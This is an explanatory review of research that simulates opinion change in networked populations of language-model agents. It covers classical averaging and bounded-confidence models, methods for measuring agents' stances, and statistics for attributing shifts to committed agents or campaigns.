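# Opinion Dynamics and Persuasion in Populations of Language-Model Agents

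## What these experiments simulate, and the older models behind them

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions change in a group whose members influence one another. The social psychologist John French published one of the first mathematical models of the process in 1956, and statisticians, physicists and computer scientists have added many more since. In most of these models, an opinion is a number, and each member revises their own by simple arithmetic on the other members' numbers.

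In the 2020s researchers began to replace the arithmetic with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They create tens to thousands of agents, each an instance of a language model with its own prompt and record of past opinions. The agents, connected in a network, exchange written messages about a disputed claim, for example that vaccination should be compulsory. Researchers often add a biased source that keeps pushing one side, such as a news outlet, a ranked feed, a campaign, or a committed agent, whose position they hold fixed for the whole run. Then they record how the distribution of opinions changes.

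An agent's "opinion" in this work is its stance, meaning the position its text expresses, converted to a number on a scale. The method does not require language models to believe anything.

### One round of a simulation

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, use about the simplest design there is. Fifty agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.2 model, discuss one policy question, and every agent sees what every other agent writes. Stances run from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Most of the agents are neutral, which means only that they are free to revise; they start at −1, 0 or +1. Between zero and ten committed agents sit at +2 throughout. One round goes like this:

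1. For each agent, the software assembles a prompt containing the topic, the agent's previous stance, the justification it wrote for that stance, and the current stances and justifications of all the other agents.
2. The prompt ends with an instruction to reflect on the discussion. The agent may change its stance, but by no more than one category.
3. The language model writes a stance and a short justification.
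4. A parser finds the stance in the text and converts it to a number. Another piece of code enforces the one-category limit, in case the model ignored it.
5. The new stance and justification go into everybody else's prompt for the next round.

Committed agents go through the same loop and write a new justification each round, but their number stays at +2. The run stops after ten rounds. Because of the one-category limit, an agent that starts at −1 needs at least three rounds to reach +2.

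Other studies vary nearly every step. Many open the prompt with a persona, such as an age, an occupation and a political leaning. News outlets and campaigns, like neighbors, are represented by text in the prompt. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), agents post one at a time in random order. Each agent reads a few randomly chosen earlier posts from its neighbors, writes a private justification of its position, and then writes a public post. A separate model scores the public post for stance. The prompt also includes the agent's starting opinion, whereas the prompt of Berjawi and colleagues includes only its most recent one. In the classical models, this difference determines whether agents reach agreement or continue to disagree.

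### Stand-ins for people, or AI systems in their own right

Researchers run these experiments to aid social simulation or to help design systems in which several models work together. Some papers, such as *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), give both reasons.

In the first use, the agents stand in for people, because experiments on human social networks are slow and expensive, and some, such as flooding a town with propaganda, would be unethical. An early example is a networked study with language models by Chuang and colleagues (2024). In the second use, the agents themselves are the subject of study. Probine and colleagues point to influence operations that use language models and to social platforms where all the users are models. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, arguing that populations of AI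 agents deserve study in their own right, whether or not they resemble human societies.

The same result means different things depending on whether the agents represent people or are studied as AI agents. Suppose that fifty agents start out evenly divided over climate policy, with no biased source present, and that after ten rounds nearly all of them favor strong action. If the agents represent people, this is probably a fault in the simulation, since real populations do not usually reach agreement in ten conversations. The likely cause is the model's default stance, the position it moves towards regardless of the stance the researchers assigned to it. If the question is how AI agents behave together, the default stance is part of the finding, and anyone who deploys such agents would want to know about it.

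Each use needs different evidence, and a claim about people needs a comparison with people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found that studies often assume that language models represent individuals accurately, and that validation sometimes consists of asking a language model how believable its own output is. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that an agent can produce a convincing transcript for a given kind of voter and still reach its decisions by a process quite unlike that voter's.

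Simulations can support claims about AI systems without human data, but only if their agents resemble the ones in actual use. Lee and colleagues propose that a real society of agents has four properties: the agents pursue their own individual objectives, operate under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over a long time. They judge that existing simulations have only some of these properties. For example, one with 10,000 agents has the scale but not the individual objectives. By that standard, a ten-round discussion in which agents gain nothing by persuading each other tests how a model responds to messages, but is only a rough guide to how deployed agents would behave.

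### Averaging, and what one fixed agent does to it

The classical models matter here because they state exactly what a committed agent should achieve under given assumptions. The simplest is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates. In each round, every agent adopts a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' stances:

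$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the stance of agent $i$ after round $t$, $n$ is the number of agents, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. Agent $i$ gives itself weight $w_{ii}$. No weight is negative, and the weights each agent gives add up to 1.

The model predicts consensus under weak conditions. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) shows that if every agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the group reaches consensus whenever at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

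In this example, three agents, A, B and C, are connected in a line, a network that Proskurnikov and Tempo also use. A and C each exchange messages with B but not with each other. Each agent updates its opinion to the equally weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbors'. A starts at +2, and B and C start at −1.

- In round 1, A moves to (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and B to (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0. C computes (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 and stays put, because its only neighbor agreed with it.
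- In round 2, A moves to (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, B to (0.5 + 0 − 1)/3 ≈ −0.17, and C to (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5.

The three stances converge to −1/7, or about −0.14, which is slightly below their starting average of 0 because B, in the middle, has more weight. The final value is 2/7 of A's starting stance plus 3/7 of B's and 2/7 of C's.

If A instead stays fixed at +2, B and C still move to 0 and −1 in round 1. In round 2, B moves to (2 + 0 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33 and C to −0.5. C is still where it was after two rounds of the first run, because fixing A first affects B in round 2 and C in round 3. The final outcome does change, because B and C now converge to +2. After round 1, B is 2 points short of A and C is 3 points short, and every later round multiplies both gaps by 5/6. By round 10, B is at 1.61 and C at 1.42. By round 20, both are within a tenth of a point of +2.

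The same result holds for any number of agents in any network, as long as one agent is fixed and its influence can reach all the others. Averaging never increases the largest gap between the fixed agent's stance and another agent's. Once enough rounds have passed for the fixed agent's influence to reach the most distant agent, every stance contains some share of the fixed one. If the smallest such share is $p$, the largest gap is now at most $1-p$ times its original size. The gap shrinks by at least this factor every time that many rounds pass, so it goes to zero. The size of the population and the weight that agents give to the fixed one affect only how long this takes.

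The result no longer holds if a second fixed agent has a different position. If C also stays fixed, at −1, B settles halfway between its two neighbors, at 0.5.

### Retention

Models in which everybody ends up agreeing are poor descriptions of most societies. The psychologist Robert Abelson noticed in 1964 that a very broad class of models had this property, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting split. One answer came from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, agents average as before but also keep returning to where they began:

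$$x_i(t+1)=r_i\,x_i(0)+(1-r_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

The new symbol $r_i$ is retention, the weight that agent $i$ gives to its own starting opinion $x_i(0)$. It lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent follows the DeGroot model, and at 1 it never moves. (Readers who go to the papers should check the notation. Berjawi and colleagues write λ for retention, while Proskurnikov and Tempo write λ for its opposite, openness to influence.)

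In this run, A stays fixed at +2, and B and C have a retention of one half. In round 1, B's opinion becomes half of its starting value of −1 plus half of the neighborhood average of 0, which is −0.5. The table compares this run with the other two.

| Stances of A, B, C | Round 1 | Round 2 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging, all free | 0.5, 0, −1 | 0.25, −0.17, −0.5 | −0.14 for all |
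| Averaging, A fixed | 2, 0, −1 | 2, 0.33, −0.5 | 2 for all |
| A fixed, B and C with retention 0.5 | 2, −0.5, −1 | 2, −0.42, −0.88 | 2, −0.36, −0.79 |

With retention, B and C never reach the middle of the scale. Even much weaker retention keeps A from pulling them all the way. At 0.1, B stops at 0.98 and C at 0.62. A tenth of the weight has this effect because it draws B and C back toward their starting opinions in every round, against A's influence.

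So the model predicts lasting disagreement. According to Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), when there is enough influence between the agents, they reach consensus only if all those with some retention agreed at the start. The paper repeats an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four agents begin at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third agent's opinion never changes. Plain averaging would bring all four to 75. With retention between about 0.2 and 0.3 for the three free agents, the four end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, this is one of the few opinion models that experiments have validated for small and medium-sized groups of people.

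How much a language-model agent retains its starting opinion probably depends in part on the prompt. Probine and colleagues use a prompt that restates the starting opinion every time, so it can influence each round directly. If the prompt includes only the latest stance, the starting opinion can affect later rounds only through the stances and texts that came after it.

### Bounded confidence

In the two models above, a neighbor's opinion counts however far away it is. Bounded-confidence models drop that assumption: agents are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, all agents update at once, and each moves to the plain average of every opinion within its range:

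$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\in S_i}x_j(t),\qquad S_i=\text{all } j \text{ with } |x_j(t)-x_i(t)|\le\varepsilon$$

The confidence threshold $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in opinion at which one agent can still influence another. $S_i$ is the set of agents whose opinions after round $t$ are within $\varepsilon$ of agent $i$'s, including $i$ itself, and $m_i$ is the number of agents in that set.

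Agents typically end up in clusters, and the threshold determines how many. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents at random positions between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.01, 38 separate opinions remained. With 0.15 the agents formed two camps, and with 0.25 they all agreed. The two camps form even though a chain of near neighbors links every agent to every other at the start. Agents at the extremes have neighbors on only one side, so they move inwards and bunch together. The bunches then draw in agents from the thinner regions next to them, until the middle empties and a gap wider than the threshold separates the camps. Agents can't influence each other across this gap, so it never closes.

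Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, have agents meet in random pairs instead. If two agents with opinions $x$ and $x'$ differ by less than a threshold $d$, both move towards each other:

$$x\leftarrow x+\mu\,(x'-x),\qquad x'\leftarrow x'+\mu\,(x-x')$$

The number $\mu$, between 0 and 0.5, is the fraction of the distance between two agents' opinions that each agent moves; at 0.5 they meet in the middle. It mostly affects the speed. The threshold $d$ again decides the outcome. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, a companion paper by Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001), gives the rule of thumb that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of clusters is roughly the whole-number part of $1/(2d)$. A threshold of 0.2 gives two. The paper also found that a few agents with a higher threshold can undo the split. When 8 agents had a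 threshold of 0.4 and the other 192 had 0.2, two clusters formed first and then slowly merged into one.

Under bounded confidence, a committed agent with an extreme opinion can move others less than one with a moderate opinion, which neither of the averaging models allows. Suppose that B and C in the earlier example are at −1, and that an agent can influence another only if their opinions differ by at most 1 point. If A is fixed at +2, it is 3 points away and has no effect. If A is fixed at 0, it is just close enough to move B, B then moves C, and both eventually reach 0.

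### What language adds, and what it costs

Opinions in the everyday sense are pieces of text that contain reasons and examples. *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), notes that traditional models have largely neglected such opinions and that language-model agents may change this. A committed agent in the DeGroot model contributes the same number every round, +2 times a weight, whereas one in the simulation by Berjawi and colleagues contributes a new argument each round and can respond to what others said in the round before. Framing can matter too. A message that defends compulsory vaccination as protection for infants and one that defends it as a saving for hospitals may both score +2 but affect readers differently.

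Language models also bring in knowledge from their training, so a population of agents can move outside its initial range of stances. Ten agents that all start at 0 or +1 could finish at +2 with no biased source present, because the model can produce an argument that nobody in the network supplied. This can't happen in averaging models such as DeGroot's, because an average always lies between the numbers that went into it. Probine and colleagues allow for such shifts by adding a third term to the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, a constant pull towards a position that depends on the model and the topic.

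The drawback is that nobody knows the update rule any more. In the three-agent example, one can solve for the final stances and see why the agents reach them. In a network of language models, the weight one agent gives another might depend on the wording, the order of the messages, the length of the prompt or the subject, and no equation specifies how. Researchers have to run the system and infer the rule from its behavior. Several groups have tested whether anything like averaging describes how the agents update.

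Li and Tao observe that prompt engineering has become the de facto "dynamics layer" of these simulations, meaning that the wording of the prompt does the job that equations did in older models. Small changes to a persona, to how much history an agent sees, or to the order in which agents act can then shift the results, and a reader may mistake the shift for a fact about society. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) collects related criticisms from the literature: language models are opaque and partly random, carry cultural biases, and tend to converge on an "average persona" with less variety than real populations, which is a problem for a field that studies disagreement.

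One response is to fit a simple rule to recorded simulations and check how well it predicts new ones. This can reduce the computation a simulation needs and make it easier to understand. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) takes this approach, but states that reproducing the behavior of language-model agents does not show that the agents describe human societies.

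Berjawi and colleagues run the Friedkin-Johnsen model on the same fifty agents with the same committed minority, and attribute any difference between the two runs to the use of language. But the equation needs a retention value for the neutral agents, and they chose 0.5 without estimating it from the language model's behavior. A lower value would have brought the equation's agents closer to +2, and zero would have brought them all the way, given enough rounds. So the comparison shows how Llama 3.2 differs from one particular Friedkin-Johnsen model, and some of the difference may come from the choice of 0.5.

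## How opinions and shifts in opinion are measured

To compare a population of agents with an equation or with another population, researchers must turn what the agents write into numbers. They do this in four ways: they ask the agent to pick a point on a scale, average over the probabilities of its possible answers, have a second model score its text, or compare its text with reference texts. These methods can give different stances for the same agent, and in some designs the measurement changes what the agents do next.

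### Asking the agent to pick a point

Berjawi and colleagues use this method, the most direct of the four, with their five-point scale. The result is easy to interpret but coarse, because an agent that goes from firmly neutral to almost agreeing still counts as 0.

The layout of a question can affect an agent's answer as much as the agent's position does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared language models' survey answers when the answer options were in their original order and when they were reversed. The average answer differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To correct for this, the study used the reversed order for half of the samples.

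The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five models leaned towards "no" when asked yes/no questions in English about legal texts, whereas people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. Replacing a neutral choice (is this clause "valid" or "void"?) with a yes/no question (is it valid?) increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also gave more "no" answers when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement, so they favored the word itself rather than a position. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found a lean towards "no".

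Other models lean the other way. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, used a five-point scale and found a strong tendency to agree in Llama 3.1 and a tendency to disagree in Qwen 2.5. Nobody can therefore correct for this bias by subtracting a standard amount. What researchers can do is ask about both the statement and its negation, as Brockers and colleagues do. If an agent's answers are $s_+$ and $s_-$, and the bias adds the same amount to both, then

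$$\text{stance}=\frac{s_+-s_-}{2},\qquad \text{agreement bias}=\frac{s_++s_-}{2}$$

Suppose an agent rates "Vaccinations are necessary for public health" at +1.5 and "Vaccinations are not necessary for public health" at −0.5. Its stance is +1, and it adds half a point to any statement it rates. A study that used only the first statement would record its stance as +1.5.

Asking agents for their opinions can also influence later rounds. In the simulation by Berjawi and colleagues, each agent's rating goes into every agent's next prompt, so the others may react to the "+2" as well as to the argument. This is fine for studying agents that exchange ratings, but it makes the effect of the arguments alone hard to measure. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that such records matter. In *DEBATE*, they simulated four-person discussions that real people had already held. The agents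 converged more than the people did, and how much more depended on whether the agents' memory contained an explicit record of stances. Brockers and colleagues keep their questions from influencing later rounds by asking after each exchange and then deleting the question and answer from the agent's context.

### Averaging over answer probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers with access to these probabilities don't need to settle for the one answer the model happens to give. If $p(v)$ is the probability of the answer with value $v$, the stance is the expected value, and the Shannon entropy $H$ measures the agent's uncertainty in bits:

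$$x=\sum_v v\,p(v),\qquad H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the answer 0, 0.3 to +1 and 0.1 to −1. Its expected stance is 0.2. After it reads a message, the probabilities change to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05, and the expected stance rises to 0.45. If researchers recorded only the most probable answer, they would see a jump from 0 to +1.

Entropy can distinguish agents that have the same expected stance. On a five-point scale centered on 0, an agent that is certain to answer 0 has an entropy of zero. An agent that gives all five answers equal probability also has an expected stance of 0, but its entropy is 2.32 bits, the maximum. Brockers and colleagues found that higher entropy was correlated with more variable opinion shifts in the next round. This supports interpreting entropy as uncertainty, although the correlation ranged from weak to strong depending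 on the model.

The scale can be much finer than five points. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asks how probable a claim is and has the model answer with two digits, from 00 to 99. The probability $p(k)$ of an answer $k$ is the probability of its first digit times the probability of its second digit given the first. The stance is the expected value over all hundred answers, divided by 99 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

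$$x=\frac{1}{99}\sum_{k=0}^{99}k\,p(k)$$

Repeated readings of the same context agreed to within 0.005, so the instrument has little random error. The readings may still differ from what the model would write if it could answer freely.

The consistency of a model's survey answers depends on how they are obtained. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, generated 32 million simulated survey answers with ten models, using eight ways of obtaining an answer. They checked whether the answers stayed the same when they reversed the options or labeled them with letters, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, kappa was only 0.27 when answers were read from the probabilities of the first token, 0.74 when the model was restricted to the valid options, and 0.76 when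 it wrote freely and its text was then classified. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size that many opinion simulations use, even the last two methods scored only about 0.5.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. But they were trying to predict human answers, and a researcher who wants to detect small shifts in one model's answers to a fixed question may still prefer token probabilities. Access to these probabilities is also limited. OpenAI's interface, for example, returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and developers of the strongest models often don't provide full probabilities.

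### Having a second model score the text

A separate model, often called a stance probe, can also rate what the agents write, so the agents never see a scale. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) has thirty agents discuss a claim and saves every opinion as text. After the run, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each text from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance). It reads the texts in batches of twenty, with two extra texts of known stance in each batch. If the probe misreads these, the researchers repeat the batch or treat its scores as missing. Because scoring happens after the run, the agents can't react to the scores. Other researchers can also rescore the saved texts with a different probe.

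The main difficulty is that people disagree about what a text expresses. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements from deliberations as opposing, neutral or supporting. All four agreed on only 15 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.558. The researchers then compared how closely a language model's labels and one student's labels matched the consensus of the other three students. The model's labels were at least as close in 94% of the comparisons. A model can therefore be about as good as a single human rater and still be unreliable on a single statement, so averages over many statements are safer.

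Validation on easy texts can hide a model's errors in labeling opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports perfect agreement between GPT-4.1 and two human annotators on 100 arguments, but every argument came from a model told to agree or disagree strongly. Agents in a simulation often hold views between those extremes.

A probe can also rank texts correctly but get the distances between them wrong. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that scores from language models were distributed differently from a reference scale built on human comparisons, and differently from one another. Correlation, the usual check, does not depend on the scale of the scores. If a probe halved every stance score, its scores would correlate perfectly with the true ones, but the measured mean shift would be half the true shift, and the measured variance would be a quarter of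 the true variance.

Nasim and Fay checked their probe against a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 320 opinions (40 for each of eight claims). The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92; unlike correlation, alpha penalizes differences in scale. The two probes put 86% of the opinions in the same band (rejecting, undecided or accepting) and disagreed about the sign of only four. The larger model's scores were 0.04 higher on average. The agreement is good, but both probes belong to the same model family and may make the same mistakes, and Nasim and Fay did not compare the scores with human judgments.

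They do check the probe against one thing other than a model's reading, the starting attitude they assigned to each agent. The probe recovered those attitudes with a correlation of 0.97 and an average error of 0.15. An agent just told to sound skeptical probably expresses its attitude more clearly than one that has been through twenty rounds of discussion, so later errors could be larger. Chuang and colleagues, who also use a model to score public posts, went further and repeated the analysis with human labels, which gave the same overall pattern of results.

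### Comparing the text with reference texts

Probine and colleagues use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embed the agent's post $t$ and two reference texts, one for the claim and one against it, and subtract:

$$x=\operatorname{sim}(t,a_{\text{pro}})-\operatorname{sim}(t,a_{\text{anti}})$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A post with a similarity of 0.7 to the supporting text and 0.4 to the opposing one scores 0.3. The method takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. However, it needs a suitable embedding model, because ordinary ones mostly capture a text's subject, which is the same in "I support gun control" and "I oppose gun control". Probine and colleagues use a model trained to separate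 opposing stances.

The score has no natural unit, so 0.3 doesn't mean that an agent is 30% of the way to full agreement. Rephrasing the reference texts mainly stretched or compressed the scale. For Qwen 3 agents discussing vaccines, the scores from different reference texts also correlated less closely. A shift of 0.2 on one topic may therefore not equal a shift of 0.2 on another.

The researchers checked the scores against their own ratings of 100 climate messages, and the two correlated moderately. The method did well on messages that strongly agreed that humans cause climate change, but was noisier on skeptical ones. Noise adds to the measured variance, so if agents moved from skepticism to agreement, the population could appear to lose more diversity than it did.

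When an agent hasn't written anything yet, Probine and colleagues score the prompt that assigned its starting opinion. For the first change in an agent's opinion, they therefore compare a sentence written by the researchers with a post written by the model, and some of the measured change could come from the difference in style.

### Describing the whole population

Once researchers have a numerical stance for each agent, they need to summarize how stances changed across the population. In the formulas below, $x_i(t)$ is the stance of agent $i$ after round $t$, $n$ is the number of agents, $\bar{x}(t)$ is their mean stance, $T$ is the last round of exposure, and $b$ is the position that the biased source promotes.

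- **Mean shift** is the change in the average stance, $\bar{x}(T)-\bar{x}(0)$.
- **Distance to the biased position** is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i(T)-b|$.
- **Variance** is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i(t)-\bar{x}(t))^2$, the usual measure of stance diversity. Chuang and colleagues use the change in its square root, the standard deviation.
- **Shares** are the fractions of agents that reject the claim ($x_i\le-\tau$), are undecided ($|x_i|<\tau$) or accept it ($x_i\ge\tau$). Nasim and Fay set the cutoff $\tau$ at 0.5.
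- **Wasserstein-1 distance** is the smallest average distance that agents would have to move to turn one distribution into another. For two populations of equal size, one sorts both from lowest to highest, pairs them off in that order, and averages the gaps:

$$W_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|x_{(k)}-y_{(k)}|$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ and $y_{(k)}$ are the $k$-th lowest stances in the two populations.

Berjawi and colleagues compute the first two over neutral agents only. This is important because if ten of fifty agents start at +2 and the other forty average 0, the mean of all fifty is already 0.4 before any agent has changed position.

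These measures can give completely different results. Suppose ten agents all start at 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, and a source promotes +1. In case A, all ten move to +0.2. In case B, six move to +1 and four to −1.

| Measure | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean shift | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance to +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.96 |
| Rejecting, undecided, accepting | 0%, 100%, 0% | 40%, 0%, 60% |
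| Wasserstein-1 distance from the start | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The mean opinion alone can't distinguish a slight shift across the population from a split into two opposing camps, because both can produce the same mean, here 0.2. The agents' average distance from the biased position doesn't distinguish them either when that position is at the end of the scale. Every agent is then on the same side of it, so the average distance is the end of the scale minus the mean (here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8).

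Variance separates the two cases, but it can be the same for groups whose opinions are distributed differently. Eight agents have a variance of 0.25 if four are at +0.5 and four at −0.5, and also if one is at +1, one at −1 and six at 0. The shares of agents in each category differ between these groups, but they depend on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the shares change when an agent moves from 0.49 to 0.51 but not when it moves from 0 to 0.49.

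Wasserstein-1 reflects how far opinions moved, which is why Ahnert and colleagues use it for ordered scales. But it doesn't measure which agents moved. If five agents at +1 and five at −1 all swapped sides, the distance would be 0, so detecting the swap requires tracking individual agents.

### Crediting the shift to a source

Language-model populations often move with no biased source present, as the example of climate policy in the previous section suggested. A mean shift under exposure therefore mixes the effect of the source with the baseline drift. To separate them, researchers run the same population without the source and subtract:

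$$\text{net shift}=\big[\bar{x}_E(T)-\bar{x}_E(0)\big]-\big[\bar{x}_0(T)-\bar{x}_0(0)\big]$$

The subscript $E$ marks the run with exposure to the source, and 0 marks the run without it. If the mean rises by 0.30 with the source and by 0.12 without it, the net shift is 0.18. When both runs start from the same stances, the starting terms cancel and the net shift is the difference between the two final means. Changes in variance need the same subtraction because populations can lose diversity without any outside influence.

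The two runs should share their network, personas and starting stances, because a difference in any of these could also make the results differ. Agents that many others read have more influence, so a network that happens to put a supporter in that position will move further towards support. A persona can make an agent more or less willing to change its mind. Agents that start far from the model's default stance also have more room to drift towards it. Nasim and Fay reuse the same twenty sets of networks, personas and starting stances across their main conditions, and compare runs that used the same set.

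For immigration with two committed agents, Berjawi and colleagues report a mean shift of 1.15 and a final distance of 1.25 from +2. These figures imply that the neutral agents started at an average of −0.40, although the design draws starting stances evenly from −1, 0 and +1, which should average about 0. In the run without committed agents, the implied starting average is −0.16. Either the two populations started with different average stances or one of the figures is wrong. Either way, it is unclear how much of the difference in shift between the runs is due to the committed agents.

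Matching also removes some measurement errors. If a probe scores every text 0.04 too favorably, the error appears in both runs and cancels. Errors that depend on the exposure remain. For example, a campaign might spread a phrase that the probe scores as support even when the agent using it is still undecided.

A strong source can still produce a small net shift. If the population drifts to +0.9 by itself on a scale that ends at +1, no source can add more than 0.1. Agents may also react to receiving any additional message, whatever it argues. Researchers could detect this with a run that uses an irrelevant or balanced message, but not with a no-exposure run.

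To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers let the agents continue after the source has gone quiet. Nasim and Fay run 25 rounds with campaigns and 8 without, and define persistence as the fraction of the net shift that remains:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{net shift at the end of the quiet rounds}}{\text{net shift at the end of exposure}}$$

If the net shift falls from 0.20 at the end of exposure to 0.05 after the quiet rounds, its persistence is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The no-exposure run has to continue through the quiet rounds too, since its population may still be drifting. The ratio means little when the shift at the end of exposure is close to zero, because a change from 0.01 to 0.03 gives a persistence of 3.

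### Counting runs, not agents

Even when all settings match, two runs will differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Researchers therefore repeat each condition, and the sample size is the number of runs, not the number of agents, because agents in the same run read each other's messages. In a run of thirty agents, one agent's striking argument may shift the opinions of the other twenty-nine. Counting this as thirty independent observations would make a single chance event look like strong evidence.

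A standard formula from survey statistics shows how large the mistake can be. If $c$ is the correlation between the final stances of agents in the same run, then $m$ runs of $n$ agents contain about as much information about the mean as this many independent agents:

$$\frac{mn}{1+(n-1)c}$$

Sixteen runs of thirty agents give 480 final stances. If stances within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the 480 provide about as much information as 31 independent stances, and treating them all as independent would make the reported margin of error almost four times too small. Adding runs improves precision, but adding agents to each run barely helps.

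In a matched design, it is natural to compute one net shift per pair of runs and analyze those shifts. Nasim and Fay average over 16 runs in most conditions and obtain 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the run-level results and measuring how much the average varies. Berjawi and colleagues run each configuration 15 times and also base their intervals on the variation between runs.

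More runs on the same claim provide no evidence about other claims. Nasim and Fay treat the topic as the unit of replication when they examine how baseline drift varies by subject, which gives them a sample of eight. By the same logic, a study that uses a single language model has a sample of one for any conclusion about language models in general.

### Convergence of wording and convergence of stance

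Agents can converge in wording or in stance without converging in both. Suppose that a committed agent keeps writing that compulsory vaccination "protects infants who are too young for the vaccine". A neutral agent might reply that protecting infants too young for the vaccine is a serious consideration, but that it remains undecided. It has adopted some of the committed agent's wording without moving towards its stance. Two other agents might both finish at +2, one because of infants and the other because of hospital costs, with few phrases in common.

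Berjawi and colleagues measure shifts in agents' stances separately from shifts in their wording. To measure wording, they embed each neutral agent's justification and average its cosine similarity to the justifications of all the committed agents in the final round. This similarity rose as they added committed agents, and it was substantial in some settings where stances had moved only moderately. They conclude that someone who saw only the text would overestimate how far the agents agree.

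This is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a cosine similarity and a shift on a five-point scale have different units and can't be compared directly. Two texts on the same subject are also fairly similar to begin with. Computing the score requires committed agents' texts, so it is unclear what the values reported for runs without committed agents refer to. Comparing the neutral agents' texts from a no-exposure run with the committed agents' texts from the matched run with exposure would give a usable baseline. Because the researchers measured similarity only in the final round, they can't tell whether agents adopt the wording before the stance.

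An embedding score depends on wording, so an agent that borrows a committed agent's phrases may register as having changed its stance. To check whether its position changed too, researchers can also ask the agent for a rating, then delete the question from its context.

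## How one agent revises its opinion after reading another's message

Suppose an agent disagrees with a claim, reads a message in favor of it, and then reports mild agreement. The message may have persuaded the agent, the agent may have drifted toward the model's default stance, as it would have after reading anything, or it may tend to agree with any statement researchers put to it. In a large network these causes mix in every round, so single exchanges between two agents provide the clearest evidence.

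### Four pulls on one agent

Brockers and colleagues treat each shift as the sum of four pulls. If $x_i(t)$ is an agent's stance before round $t$ (counting from 0) and $x_j(t)$ is the other agent's, the expected shift is

$$\Delta x_i(t)=\alpha_t\,[x_j(t)-x_i(t)]+\beta_t\,[d-x_i(t)]+\gamma_t\,[2-x_i(t)]+\kappa_t\,[x_1(0)-x_i(t)]$$

- The first term is the pull towards the other agent. It grows with the distance between the two, as in the DeGroot model.
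- The second is the pull towards $d$, the model's default stance on the topic.
- The third is the agreement bias, a pull towards +2 (strongly agree) whatever the statement. If $\gamma_t$ is negative, the agent tends to disagree.
- The last is an attachment to $x_1(0)$, the stance with which the first speaker opened the discussion. It applies only to the second speaker.

Each of the four pulls fades exponentially over the discussion, at its own rate. The first has strength $\alpha_t=\alpha e^{-t/\tau}$, which starts at $\alpha$ and drops to about 37% of that after $\tau$ rounds.

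An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to separate the partner's influence from the agent's default stance. An agent at −1 reads a message from a partner at +1. With an interaction strength $\alpha$ of 0.2, the partner pulls the agent up by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the agent's default stance is +1.5 and the default's strength $\beta$ is 0.4, the default pulls the agent up by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. With the other two terms at zero, the agent moves up by 1.4 and ends at +0.4. This is most of the way to the partner's position, but the partner caused less than a third of the movement. If the partner had been at −2, the agent would still have moved up, by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

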